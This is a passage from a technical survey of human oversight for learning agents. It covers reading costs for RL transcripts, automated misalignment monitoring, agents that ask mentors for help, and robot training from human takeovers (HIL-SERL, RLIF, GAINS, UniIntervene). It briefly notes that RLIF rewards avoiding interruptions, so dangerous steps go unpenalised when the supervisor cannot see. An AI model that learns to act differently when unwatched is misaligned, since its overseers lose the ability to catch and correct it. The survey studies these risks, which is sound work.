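A company could hire hundreds of readers, but waiting for them would also slow the training. At 1,000 tokens per answer, one person needs almost 26 hours to read the answers from a single DeepSeek step, and must finish before the next step if their judgement is to affect it. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* gives a larger step of 4,096 episodes for the main part of the training, which would take one person about five weeks to read.

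DeepSeek used a program instead of human readers to supply the rewards. The program compared final answers to mathematical problems with the known solutions and ran submitted code against test cases. It also checked that the reasoning stood between the right markers, but did not constrain its content. Objectionable reasoning would not have lowered the model's reward as long as the answer was right.

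A random sample of one in every thousand DeepSeek episodes would contain about 5,300 episodes, which one person could read in 266 hours if each were 1,000 tokens long. If none of them contained a certain kind of misbehaviour, the rule from the Blocker test would put its frequency below about 0.06 percent, which could still mean up to 3,000 cases in the full run. A sample of this size is good for finding habits, but it could miss a rare action that would be catastrophic even once.

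Investigators face the same volume of text after an accident. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an inquiry into a hacking incident that left about 1,300 agent transcripts, often millions of tokens long. A person would need 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, and the investigators had to leave the work largely to AI. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of automated monitoring that its own models go through before the human response.

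## Calling the human only when needed

People spend most of the hours counted above watching an agent do harmless things. An agent that worked alone and called a person only at dangerous moments would save nearly all of those hours. But nobody watches between calls, so if the agent fails to call, nobody else will notice the danger. Its rule for calling therefore has to catch every danger, including kinds that neither the agent nor its designers have seen.

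On a small grid, an agent can limit its questions by asking a trusted person what to do the first time it enters each cell and reusing the answer afterwards. On a 10 × 10 grid, it asks at most 100 times. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, think a similar rule may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. But like Abel and colleagues' table of vetoes, the rule works only where states recur. A robot that sees through a camera would never stop asking, because its camera images almost never repeat exactly. It has to judge whether a new situation is close enough to an old one for the old answer to hold.

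### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) turned this into a mathematical problem. An agent receives T inputs in a row. For each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, a supervisor who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of all T payoffs is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole sequence.

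Learning theorists normally add up payoffs and accept an agent whose average loss per step shrinks to zero. That standard is too weak here. An agent with a 0.9999 chance of surviving each step loses only 0.0001 per step, but has just a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can see whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival on the same inputs minus the agent's. As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks must approach zero. The agent can thus end up about as safe as its mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to be any safer. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better not to build that application.

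They also need an assumption that connects one input with another. Write μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a on input x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. *Local generalization* means that for some constant L and any two inputs,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

So if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, it loses little.

### Why rare questions are not enough

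Even under this assumption, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often can face a task in which it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that its mentor would never cause. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a task that has two possible actions and inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1. They divide this range into equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others. The risk peaks in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so that local generalization holds.

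With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. In those sections, the agent can only guess, and it picks the risky action about 450,000 times. Each risky action carries an average risk of 0.000025, so the agent's chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. With a million sections instead of 10,000, the risky action would be so mild that the agent would have an 88 percent chance of survival. In the proof, the number of sections therefore grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

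The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is not too flexible. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the wall is nearer than some fixed distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at the farther of two distances and drives on at the nearer. In the counterexample, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

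A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are chosen partly at random, so that they can't concentrate on a few points. If an opponent picks each input exactly, the proof requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that even the braking rule doesn't meet.

### The agent's procedure

The algorithm starts with a list of candidate policies, all with equal weight, and repeats these steps:

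1. On a small share of steps, chosen at random, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. On the other steps, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Among the stored answers, find the nearest input on which the mentor chose this same action.
4. If that input is too far away, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it. Otherwise take the proposed action.

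Because step 3 looks for the same action, a proposal can trigger a question even in a familiar area. Suppose the mentor has said "down" many times in and around cell 33 of the lava grid but has never said "right" anywhere near it. A proposal to go right still triggers a question.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be, since the mentor took the same action on a similar input. If n numbers describe an input, the regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

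### One run without resets

This model covers only survival, and it evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. A real-world agent must also earn rewards, and its actions determine which situations it faces next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, in which the agent gets a single run and cannot undo some of its actions. The task is hopeless without help, because if one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, the agent can't tell them apart without trying one.

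The proof has three parts. It first considers an ordinary learner that receives the correct action after every step. It then shows how many more mistakes the learner makes if it receives the correct action on only about k of the T steps. Finally, it adds the distance check, which limits the total harm to the number of mistakes × L × the permitted distance.

The last step shows that such an agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Because the agent never sees payoffs, the limit on harm holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One such function measures how much the probabilities of the next state differ between the agent's action and the mentor's. If these differences stay small in total, the agent stays in states about as good as the mentor's. Its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times the limit on harm.

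For example, suppose n = 1, L = 1 and the VC dimension is 1, ignoring constant factors. Over a million steps, the agent makes about 330 mistakes, each causing at most 0.001 harm. Over a trillion steps, it makes about 21,000 mistakes, each causing at most a millionth. The limit on total harm falls from 0.33 to 0.02, even though the agent makes many more mistakes.

The questions become rarer, but there are more and more of them. Over the trillion steps the agent asks about a billion times. If each answer took 0.8 seconds, as in Pong, the mentor would need 25 years without a break. The number of questions also depends heavily on n:

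| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A small camera image consists of thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's questions hardly become rarer when n, the count of numbers in its input, is large, and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would help a lot, since the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole range of possible inputs.

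### Assuming a list of possible worlds

Two earlier approaches avoid measuring distances. They assume instead that the agent starts with a list of possible environments that includes the true one.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes a finite list of hypotheses and a finite number of states. The agent can hand any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap, meaning a state that ruins the agent's long-term reward. The agent takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take that action too. Suppose the agent knows that there is lava on one side of cell 33 but not which side, and it wants to go right. The advisor would never go right if the lava were there, so the agent delegates. If the advisor then goes right, the agent learns that the lava is on the left and can go right by itself from then on.

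Kosoy proves an upper bound on how often the agent delegates to its advisor. The bound grows only with the fourth root of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so a horizon 10,000 times as long raises it tenfold. But doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples the bound, and a realistic list of hypotheses would be enormous. The agent can also outperform its advisor, who only has to choose the best action occasionally.

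Cohen and Hutter allow infinitely many world-models, and environments that depend on the whole past. Their agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β, for example 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. Such an agent hardly explores, so it needs a mentor to show it anything new. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would earn. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

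In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The safety result concerns any event that has never happened before, even one nobody thought of. One possible world-model matches reality until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards, and no observation can refute it before the event. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model in its set, so any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action or defers to the mentor.

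The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the model's initial probability. If that initial probability is 0.001, β must be at least 99.999 percent to guarantee a probability of at most 1 percent. The designers can't calculate the β they need for a danger they haven't thought of. Running the agent exactly would also take far more computing power than anyone has.

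| | What the agent must have at the start | What the mentor must be like | How often the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a perfect measure of similarity | Consistent across similar states | On a shrinking share of steps, very slowly if n is large |
| Kosoy | A finite list of environments and advisors that includes the true pair | Never enters a trap, sometimes takes the best action | In proportion to the fourth root of the horizon |
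| Cohen and Hutter | Lists of world-models and mentor-models that include the true ones | Trusted not to cause the catastrophe | With a probability that falls to zero, at an unknown rate |

In all of these designs, the mentor shows what to do and never has to judge the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over having a supervisor watch and intervene, because a person may fail to recognise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster but would be very unlikely to carry it out themselves.

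### Novelty, risk and a budget

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot that learns by imitating a person hands over control when its learned estimate of either novelty or risk is too high. To estimate novelty, it trains several policies on different samples of the person's data and measures how much their actions differ. Its risk estimate is one minus its predicted chance of completing the task. The robot needs the risk estimate because some familiar states leave little room for error, such as when a robot arm lowers a ring over a peg.

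The operator sets a budget, for example 1 percent of steps, and the program sets each threshold so that 1 percent of the states visited so far exceed it. The thresholds therefore depend on how much time the operator has, not on how dangerous the task is. If 5 percent of the states were dangerous, the robot would still call the operator for only the highest-scoring ones.

These are the results on a simulated ring task, where "person decides" is an earlier method in which the person watches and takes over at will. The first three columns are averages per successful training episode:

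| | Handovers | Steps by the person | Steps by the robot | Later successes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides | 1.49 | 20.3 | 97.1 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 60.0 | 73 of 100 |
| Without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 70.0 | 49 of 100 |
| Without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 104.2 | 49 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger needed 41 percent fewer handovers, but each one lasted much longer. The human controlled about 42 percent of steps, compared with 17 percent when the person decided when to take over. This extra human data, rather than better timing, may explain some of its higher success rate.

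When robots request help, the largest saving is in the time people spend watching, which the intervention rate doesn't include. Hoque and colleagues had ten people each oversee three simulated robots at once. When people decided for themselves when to take over, they had to watch all three robots constantly, and the robots completed the task 5.1 times on average. With ThriftyDAgger, people played a memory card game until a robot requested help, and the robots completed the task 9.2 times. But a poor trigger for requests can be worse than constant watching. Another method, which triggered requests by predicting how far the robot's action would differ from the person's, interrupted people 22 times, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger, and the robots completed the task only 3 times.

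### Asking after getting stuck

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) let the agent call the human after something has gone wrong. The agent learns to recognise irreversible states, such as a mug lying out of reach on the floor. When its classifier gives a probability above 50% that it is in such a state, the agent calls for a reset. The person returns the mug and labels the steps since the last reset.

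Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can label a whole recording by finding that first state. They judge the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the first irreversible state, and so on. For 25,000 steps this takes about 15 judgements. The agent also receives a penalty for entering irreversible states, so it learns to avoid them.

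In a simulated maze, the agent needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 steps, while the safety methods in the comparison needed one for every step. In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, the agent called for 80 and 124 resets, about one per 25,000 steps. Nobody has to watch the agent between calls, but it asks for help only after making a mistake, so the method suits only tasks where a person can undo the mistake.

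The agent may also fail to notice that it is stuck. Xie and colleagues warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may misclassify them as harmless and considerably delay the call for help. In the robot tasks, a scheduled reset every 100,000 or 200,000 steps limited the delay.

### A fixed amount of advice

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let the teacher decide when to give advice. The teacher was a program that had already mastered the task and could advise a student only n times. The simplest strategy is to give all the advice at the start, when the student knows least. Another is to save it for important states, where importance is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values in that state. In cell 33 of the lava grid this gap is 1 − (−200) = 201, while in cell 34, where the worst move only causes a detour, it is about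 0.17.

Even in an important state, advice doesn't help if the student was already going to act correctly. In a third strategy, the student announces each action and the teacher corrects only mistakes. If the student can't announce its actions, the teacher can try to predict them, but in one of the two test tasks it predicted only about half of them correctly, compared with a third by guessing. In tests on a driving task and Pac-Man, the effect of the same amount of advice depended on when the teacher gave it.

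The budget limits the number of pieces of advice but not the teacher's attention, since the teacher has to look at every state to decide whether to speak. This is no burden for a program, but Amir, Kamar and colleagues object in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* that such strategies assume constant monitoring, which may be too much to ask of human teachers.

The student can't simply take over the calculation, because its own value for walking into the lava is zero until its first fall. Once it has learned that "down" is worth 1, the gap in cell 33 is 1 instead of 201. Torrey and Taylor note that an earlier researcher used the gap in the learner's own values to measure its confidence. By that measure, the student is now fairly confident in cell 33, the most dangerous cell on the grid.

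### Confident and wrong

A measure of familiarity can fail in the same way. Suppose a car records only its distance from a wall. At 80 metres and 20 mph it asks its mentor, who tells it to drive on. Later it reaches the same point at 70 mph. Stopping from that speed takes 75 metres, so the mentor would brake at once. But the new case looks identical to the stored one, so the car drives on without asking, and a sixth of a second later it can no longer stop in time. If the car also recorded its speed, the two cases would differ by 50 mph and it would ask.

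The proofs by Plaut and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume local generalization, which fails if the description leaves out the speed. The proofs require a perfect measure of similarity, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something nobody knows how to build.

Asking more often can catch dangers the agent would otherwise miss, but it takes much more of the person's time. Suppose an agent gives each of a million steps a danger score and asks about the highest 1 percent, or 10,000 steps. These include 95 of the 100 dangerous steps. The other five resemble situations the agent has handled safely, and it scores them at 0.001. Even if the person answers every question perfectly, the agent has five accidents. If half of the harmless steps also score above 0.001, catching the last five requires about 500,000 questions. At 0.8 seconds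 per answer, the person's work rises from 2.2 hours to 111. Using several networks to detect unfamiliar situations doesn't solve this either, because they can all be wrong at once, as on Cao and Bansal's slippery patch.

Random questions don't depend on the agent's confidence, so they can eventually expose such an error. But an agent that asks at random on 3.2 percent of steps will, on average, act wrongly in the deceptive situation about 31 times before its first question. Each of these mistakes does very little harm under local generalization, but the car that doesn't record its speed crashes on the first one.

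## Learning from takeovers and automating them

Engineers who train real robots usually let a person take control for a few seconds and then hand it back, because vetoing the robot's next action may not fix the problem. If a robot arm has jammed a plug against a socket, for example, someone has to back the plug out and line it up again. A takeover can prevent damage, and it also shows the robot what to do in the situations its policy handles badly.

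### How HIL-SERL uses a takeover

The standard system of this kind is HIL-SERL. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train robot arms on jobs such as fitting a memory card into a motherboard, and *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025. Training goes like this:

1. A person steers the arm through the task to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples gives a reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
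2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store.
3. The robot starts practising. If it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person moves a 3D mouse, and their actions replace the robot's until they let go.
4. Every step of practice goes into a practice store. Steps under human control also go into the demonstration store.
5. Meanwhile, a second program trains the policy and the critic, drawing half of each batch from each store. It regularly sends the updated policy to the robot.

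Using two stores gives the human-controlled steps far more weight than their share of the robot's experience. If the person has controlled 2,000 of the first 20,000 steps, and the initial demonstrations are ignored, those 2,000 steps fill the demonstration half of each batch and a tenth of the other half. A tenth of the robot's experience then supplies 55 percent of its training data.

HIL-SERL learns off-policy, so it can learn from an action whether the robot or the person chose it. The critic's target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ comes from the robot's current policy, even if the person took over at s′. As in Virtual Sarsa, a takeover therefore doesn't directly lower the value of the step before it. But HIL-SERL stores only the executed action. It adds no penalty for the action the person overrode, so the robot has to learn from other experience that the overridden action was bad.

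Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that regularly finish the task, especially early on, because such takeovers make the critic overestimate values and can destabilise training. They found that the robot improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

### What the corrections added

Each final policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt onto its pulleys took 6. Training the robot to whip a block out of a Jenga tower used 30 demonstrations and no takeovers, because a person can't usefully correct the whip once it is moving.

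To measure what the takeovers contributed, Luo and colleagues removed them on three tasks and supplied 200 demonstrations instead. These are the success rates:

| | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and takeovers available | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Takeovers mattered most where the robot had to keep adjusting to what it saw. Demonstrations were enough for flipping, which is closer to a single practised movement. Reinforcement learning also mattered. Policies that only imitated people succeeded 49.7 percent of the time on average across all the tasks and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL, even though on most tasks they had learned from a comparable number of takeovers.

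A perfect score over 100 trials supports a failure rate below about 3 percent, which is excellent for assembly work but provides little evidence about rare accidents. The takeovers were also only part of the protection, since a low-level controller limited the arm's movements so that even random actions would be safe enough during training.

### The takeover as a penalty

The timing of a takeover is informative even when the correction is a poor example to imitate. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that imitated the driver would learn to brake at the last second. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, used the timing of the correction and ignored its quality. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, with no reward for the task. The robot learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers, so the car would learn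 to slow down earlier.

They tested this with simulated experts of varying skill. In the informed condition, the expert usually took over when its own action was clearly better than the robot's according to a separate, more reliable value function. In the random condition, takeovers came at arbitrary times. The table gives results for the weakest experts, on a scale where a good reference policy scores 100. HG-DAgger is a method that only imitates the corrections:

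| | Expert's own score | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A supervisor who performs a task badly can still teach it well if they know when things are going wrong. A robot arm supervised by a real person learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, and it succeeded every time in testing.

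The theoretical guarantee is too strong, though. Luo and colleagues give a bound under which a policy that minimises takeovers can be much better than the expert's own, as long as the expert judges well. But in their model the expert compares the robot's action with what the expert would do, so a robot that exactly copies a bad expert gets no more takeovers than an excellent robot. In a single-state example with γ = 0.9, one action earns 1 per step, the other earns 0, and the expert always picks the worthless one. A robot that copies this expert loses the full discounted return of 10, but if the expert tolerates differences of up to 0.1, the loss should be at most 1 according to the bound.

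RLIF also trains the robot to avoid interruptions, which is the tendency Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent. This is harmless if the robot can avoid them only by behaving well. But if the supervisor looks away or the robot's arm hides the workpiece, a dangerous step gets a reward of 0, the same as a good one.

### Recording both actions

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot without any task reward. Their method, PVP4Real, stores both the person's action and the policy's proposed action that it replaced. It trains the critic to assign +1 to the person's action and −1 to the rejected one. Ordinary updates with a reward of zero then spread these values to other states, and an imitation term keeps the policy close to what the person did.

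On the lava grid, suppose the robot moves down from 34 to 33 and proposes going right, and the person takes over and moves down to the goal. The three methods record this differently:

| | HIL-SERL | RLIF | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34, down to 33 | reward 0 | reward −1 | reward 0; value tends towards 0.9 |
| 33, right (proposed) | nothing | nothing | value −1 |
| 33, down to the goal (by the person) | reward +1 | reward 0 | value +1 |

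RLIF penalizes the correct move into cell 33 because the robot never executed its bad proposal. This matters less on a real robot that acts many times a second, since the step before a takeover is usually part of the same mistake. PVP4Real has the opposite effect. It gives the person's action in cell 33 a value of 1, so moving into that cell becomes worth up to γ × 1 = 0.9. The robot may therefore favour places where someone once had to take over, although it has also learned what to do there.

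Each run had 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and took less than 15 minutes in total. In a corridor, Peng and colleagues tested the delivery robot 20 times on each of four skills and compared it with a policy that had imitated a similar amount of human driving:

| | PVP4Real | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
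| Avoiding a moving person | 90% | 45% |
| Stopping for someone who suddenly appears | 100% | 60% |

This is impressive for seven minutes of teaching. But the robot still collided or got stuck in one of every ten encounters with a moving person, so it was far from ready to work without a supervisor.

### Operators who disagree with themselves

Methods that learn from the timing of a takeover need that timing to be accurate. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured its consistency by showing two operators 100 videos of robots failing, five times each, and having them mark when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A robot that acts ten times a second would take 33 steps in that time, and the penalty could fall on any of them.

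Their method gives a reward of −1 for the step before a takeover and +10 for success. The critic estimates the whole range of likely returns for each action, not only the average. The robot then samples several actions and picks the one with the best average over the lower part of its range. Suppose pushing a box fast returns 9 half the time and −1 half the time, while pushing it slowly always returns 3. The fast push has the higher average, 4, but over the worst 70 percent of outcomes it averages only 1.9, so the robot pushes slowly.

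In a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS reached 94 percent success, well ahead of RLIF and HIL-SERL. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell and training had an average of 28 more safety violations. On two real tasks, the robot passed 90 percent success within an hour. One weakness of the simulated comparison is that people decided when to take over but a trained policy supplied the corrections, and in the two tasks where GAINS had its clearest lead, Zhang and colleagues had trained that policy with GAINS itself.

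People vary in how they correct a robot as well as when. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) introduced SiLRI, which estimates how uncertain human behaviour is in each state and adjusts how strongly the robot imitates it there. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to each direction of movement separately. It predicts the person's average correction and its spread, divides the robot's distance from that average by the spread, and limits the square of the result. Suppose people lift the gripper by the same amount to within about 1 mm but vary by 10 mm sideways. A 5 mm departure then counts as 25 vertically but only 0.25 sideways, so the robot is free to find its own sideways position.

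Averaging safety corrections could go wrong. If half the supervisors steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average correction points straight at the obstacle, and the large spread between corrections loosens the limit.

BEE starts from a large pretrained network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It reached between 85 and 100 percent success on three real-world tasks. But a pretrained robot can still need a lot of human control during training. People controlled 12 percent of training steps when the robot was learning to plug in a phone charger and 65 percent when it was learning to align a cloth.

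A supervisor concerned only with safety might not demonstrate the task at all, and just pull the robot away from danger. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, tested this case with a robot that had to move a bag of sand. Their method stores both actions, like PVP4Real, and moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The weight on this lesson is

1 / (1 + e^(−A))

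where A is the critic's value for the person's action minus its value for what the robot would do now. The weight is 0.5 when the two are equally good and falls as the robot's action becomes the better one.

| | Takeovers that help with the task | Takeovers that only move the robot to safety |
|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 68% | 52% |
| SiLRI | 66% | 30% |

SiLRI's success rate fell by more than half, probably because imitating a retreat teaches the robot to retreat. OHP-RL's fell less, but it also learned worse from a supervisor who thought only about safety. In the same paper's standard tests, HIL-SERL moved the sandbag successfully only 16 percent of the time, whereas its perfect scores come from its creators' own tasks.

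### Takeovers by a program

All these methods still need a person to decide when to take over. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to replace that person, called AutoSERL. A program compares the robot's position with a section of one recorded demonstration, and this section moves forward as the attempt proceeds. If the robot strays more than 2 cm from it, the program steers the robot back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards. If the robot stops making progress near the object, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The program stops intervening once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten takeovers.

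These are the minutes of training each method needed before the robot succeeded in 50 out of 50 tests:

| | AutoSERL, 1 demonstration | HIL-SERL, 20 demonstrations and a person |
|---|---|---|
| USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Drawer | 45 | 45 |

The program did at least as well as the person on five of the six tasks. But nothing in the scene varied between episodes, which suits a method built around one fixed path. Without the replay rule, the robot learned the two plug tasks less well than with no takeovers, because the program sometimes steered it along the path into positions where it was likely to get stuck. A person still had to label each attempt as a success or failure.

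Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, make a claim about what human supervisors spend their effort on. They argue that most takeovers during robot training rescue a robot that is getting nowhere, and that danger is a smaller part of the cost. Their program therefore watches for lack of progress. It estimates progress V on a scale from 0 to 1 and computes

R = (1 − V) × [(ε − ΔV₀) + g(ε − ΔV₁) + g²(ε − ΔV₂) + …]

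where ε is the progress it expects per step, ΔV₀ is the latest change in V, ΔV₁ is the one before, and g is a number below 1 that gives older changes less weight. Take ε = 0.02 and g = 0.9. If V has stayed at 0.3 for three steps, those steps give R = 0.7 × 0.02 × 2.71 = 0.038. The same pause at V = 0.9 gives only 0.005, and a robot that gains 0.02 on every step scores zero.

When a network's estimate of R gets too high, the program searches a memory of earlier takeovers for a similar situation and finds a good state that the robot later reached in that episode. A second policy then steers the robot towards that state. In tests on five real tasks, average success rose from 81 percent with HIL-SERL to 88 percent, and the human intervention rate fell from 34.3 to 14.6 percent. With 20 test episodes per task, the higher success rate means seven more successes in 100 episodes, which could easily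 be chance. The drop in the intervention rate is much larger and appeared on every task.

However, lack of progress is a poor warning of danger. If a glass of water stands between a robot arm and its target, an arm that takes the shortest route makes good progress until it hits the glass. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that people remain important for rare and unsafe failures. A Blocker, which learns from a person's vetoes, targets those failures but does not help a robot that is stuck and safe.

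### Learning which kind of help to use

Before training starts, UniIntervene learns when and how to intervene, so it can't adjust as the robot improves. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026), learns this during training. At each decision point, a scheduler gives control to the robot's own policy, a controller that steers towards a successful demonstration, or a program called CodePolicy. CodePolicy estimates where the objects are and combines ready-made movements, such as opening the gripper and trying the grasp again.

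The scheduler is itself a Q-learner. If an option runs for k steps, its target is

(task reward − cost of help − cost of time) + γᵏ × (value of the best option available next)

The penalties encourage the program to return control as soon as the robot can manage. The program also regularly switches the help off for a while to test what the robot can do alone. It lengthens these trials after the robot passes several in a row and shortens them after a safety failure.

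Lin and colleagues compared four systems on five tasks, with 60 test episodes each:

| | Average success | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The person or one of the two helper programs controlled 56 percent of all training steps, so the last figure shows that the programs had largely taken over the person's job, not that the robot learned almost alone. The robot did become more independent. On a ring-moving task, its own policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent during training, and its success rate when tested alone rose from zero to 88 percent.

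Most of the help came from CodePolicy, into which the designers had already built knowledge of how to do the task. On the two tasks where Lin and colleagues removed it, and no person stepped in to compensate, success fell to zero. Removing the other helper instead left success at about 50 percent. Choosing between the three options at random, with fixed probabilities, still gave 75 and 80 percent, compared with 88 and 85 percent for the learned scheduler. The intervention rate doesn't count the human work of building CodePolicy.

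### Minutes of control and hours of watching

The human intervention rate is hard to compare between papers. The two UniIntervene papers share three tasks, and HIL-SERL's rate on them differs widely:

| | HIL-SERL in *UniIntervene* | HIL-SERL in *UniIntervene++* |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a tube | 30.2% | 39.65% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 30.5% | 63.11% |
| Folding a towel | 49.8% | 76.57% |

UniIntervene's own rates for the tube and the whiteboard are the same in both papers, but its rate for the towel is 24.1 percent in the first and 32.3 percent in the second. An operator who steps in sooner or keeps control longer raises the rate without any change to the algorithm. The length of training also affects it, since 1,000 steps of human control make up 10 percent of a run of 10,000 steps but only 2 percent of a run of 50,000. Some papers track the rate during training. In its creators' experiments,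 HIL-SERL's rate fell to zero by the end of training, but its average over the whole run could still have been high. Comparisons are therefore informative only within a paper, and the drop from 34.3 percent in one paper to 0.77 percent in the other doesn't measure progress between June and October.

Even within one paper, the rate counts only the time a person spends in control. UniIntervene++ trained on the ring task for 131 minutes, with a person in control for 0.30 percent of the steps, or about 24 seconds. HIL-SERL's rate on that task was 39.15 percent, or about 51 minutes in a run of the same length. Saving 50 minutes of steering is a real gain because the work is skilled and tiring. But Lin and colleagues kept a person available to override the robot, and they report that most of the remaining takeovers came early in training, when the robot could enter unsafe states. This override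 protects the robot only if someone is watching, so the supervisor still has to be there for up to 131 minutes.

Those minutes may also be harder to supervise well. A person using HIL-SERL steers for much of the session, so they have a reason to follow what the robot is doing. UniIntervene++ has them wait through two hours of harmless movements for a few seconds of danger, much like the subjects of the vigilance experiments.

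## Replacing hand-given rewards with a learned judge

AutoSERL steers a straying robot back onto its path without human help, but someone still has to mark every attempt as a success or a failure. To avoid this labour, researchers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a neural network called a *reward model* to predict them, and let it reward the agent from then on. TAMER, which predicts a teacher's feedback on each action, was an early example, but its creators used it on tasks that an agent could learn quickly.

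### Comparing pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, extended the idea to Atari games and simulated robots, which need far more experience than a person could watch. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions as its only rewards.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or says they can't tell.
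3. Another program keeps retraining the reward model on these answers.

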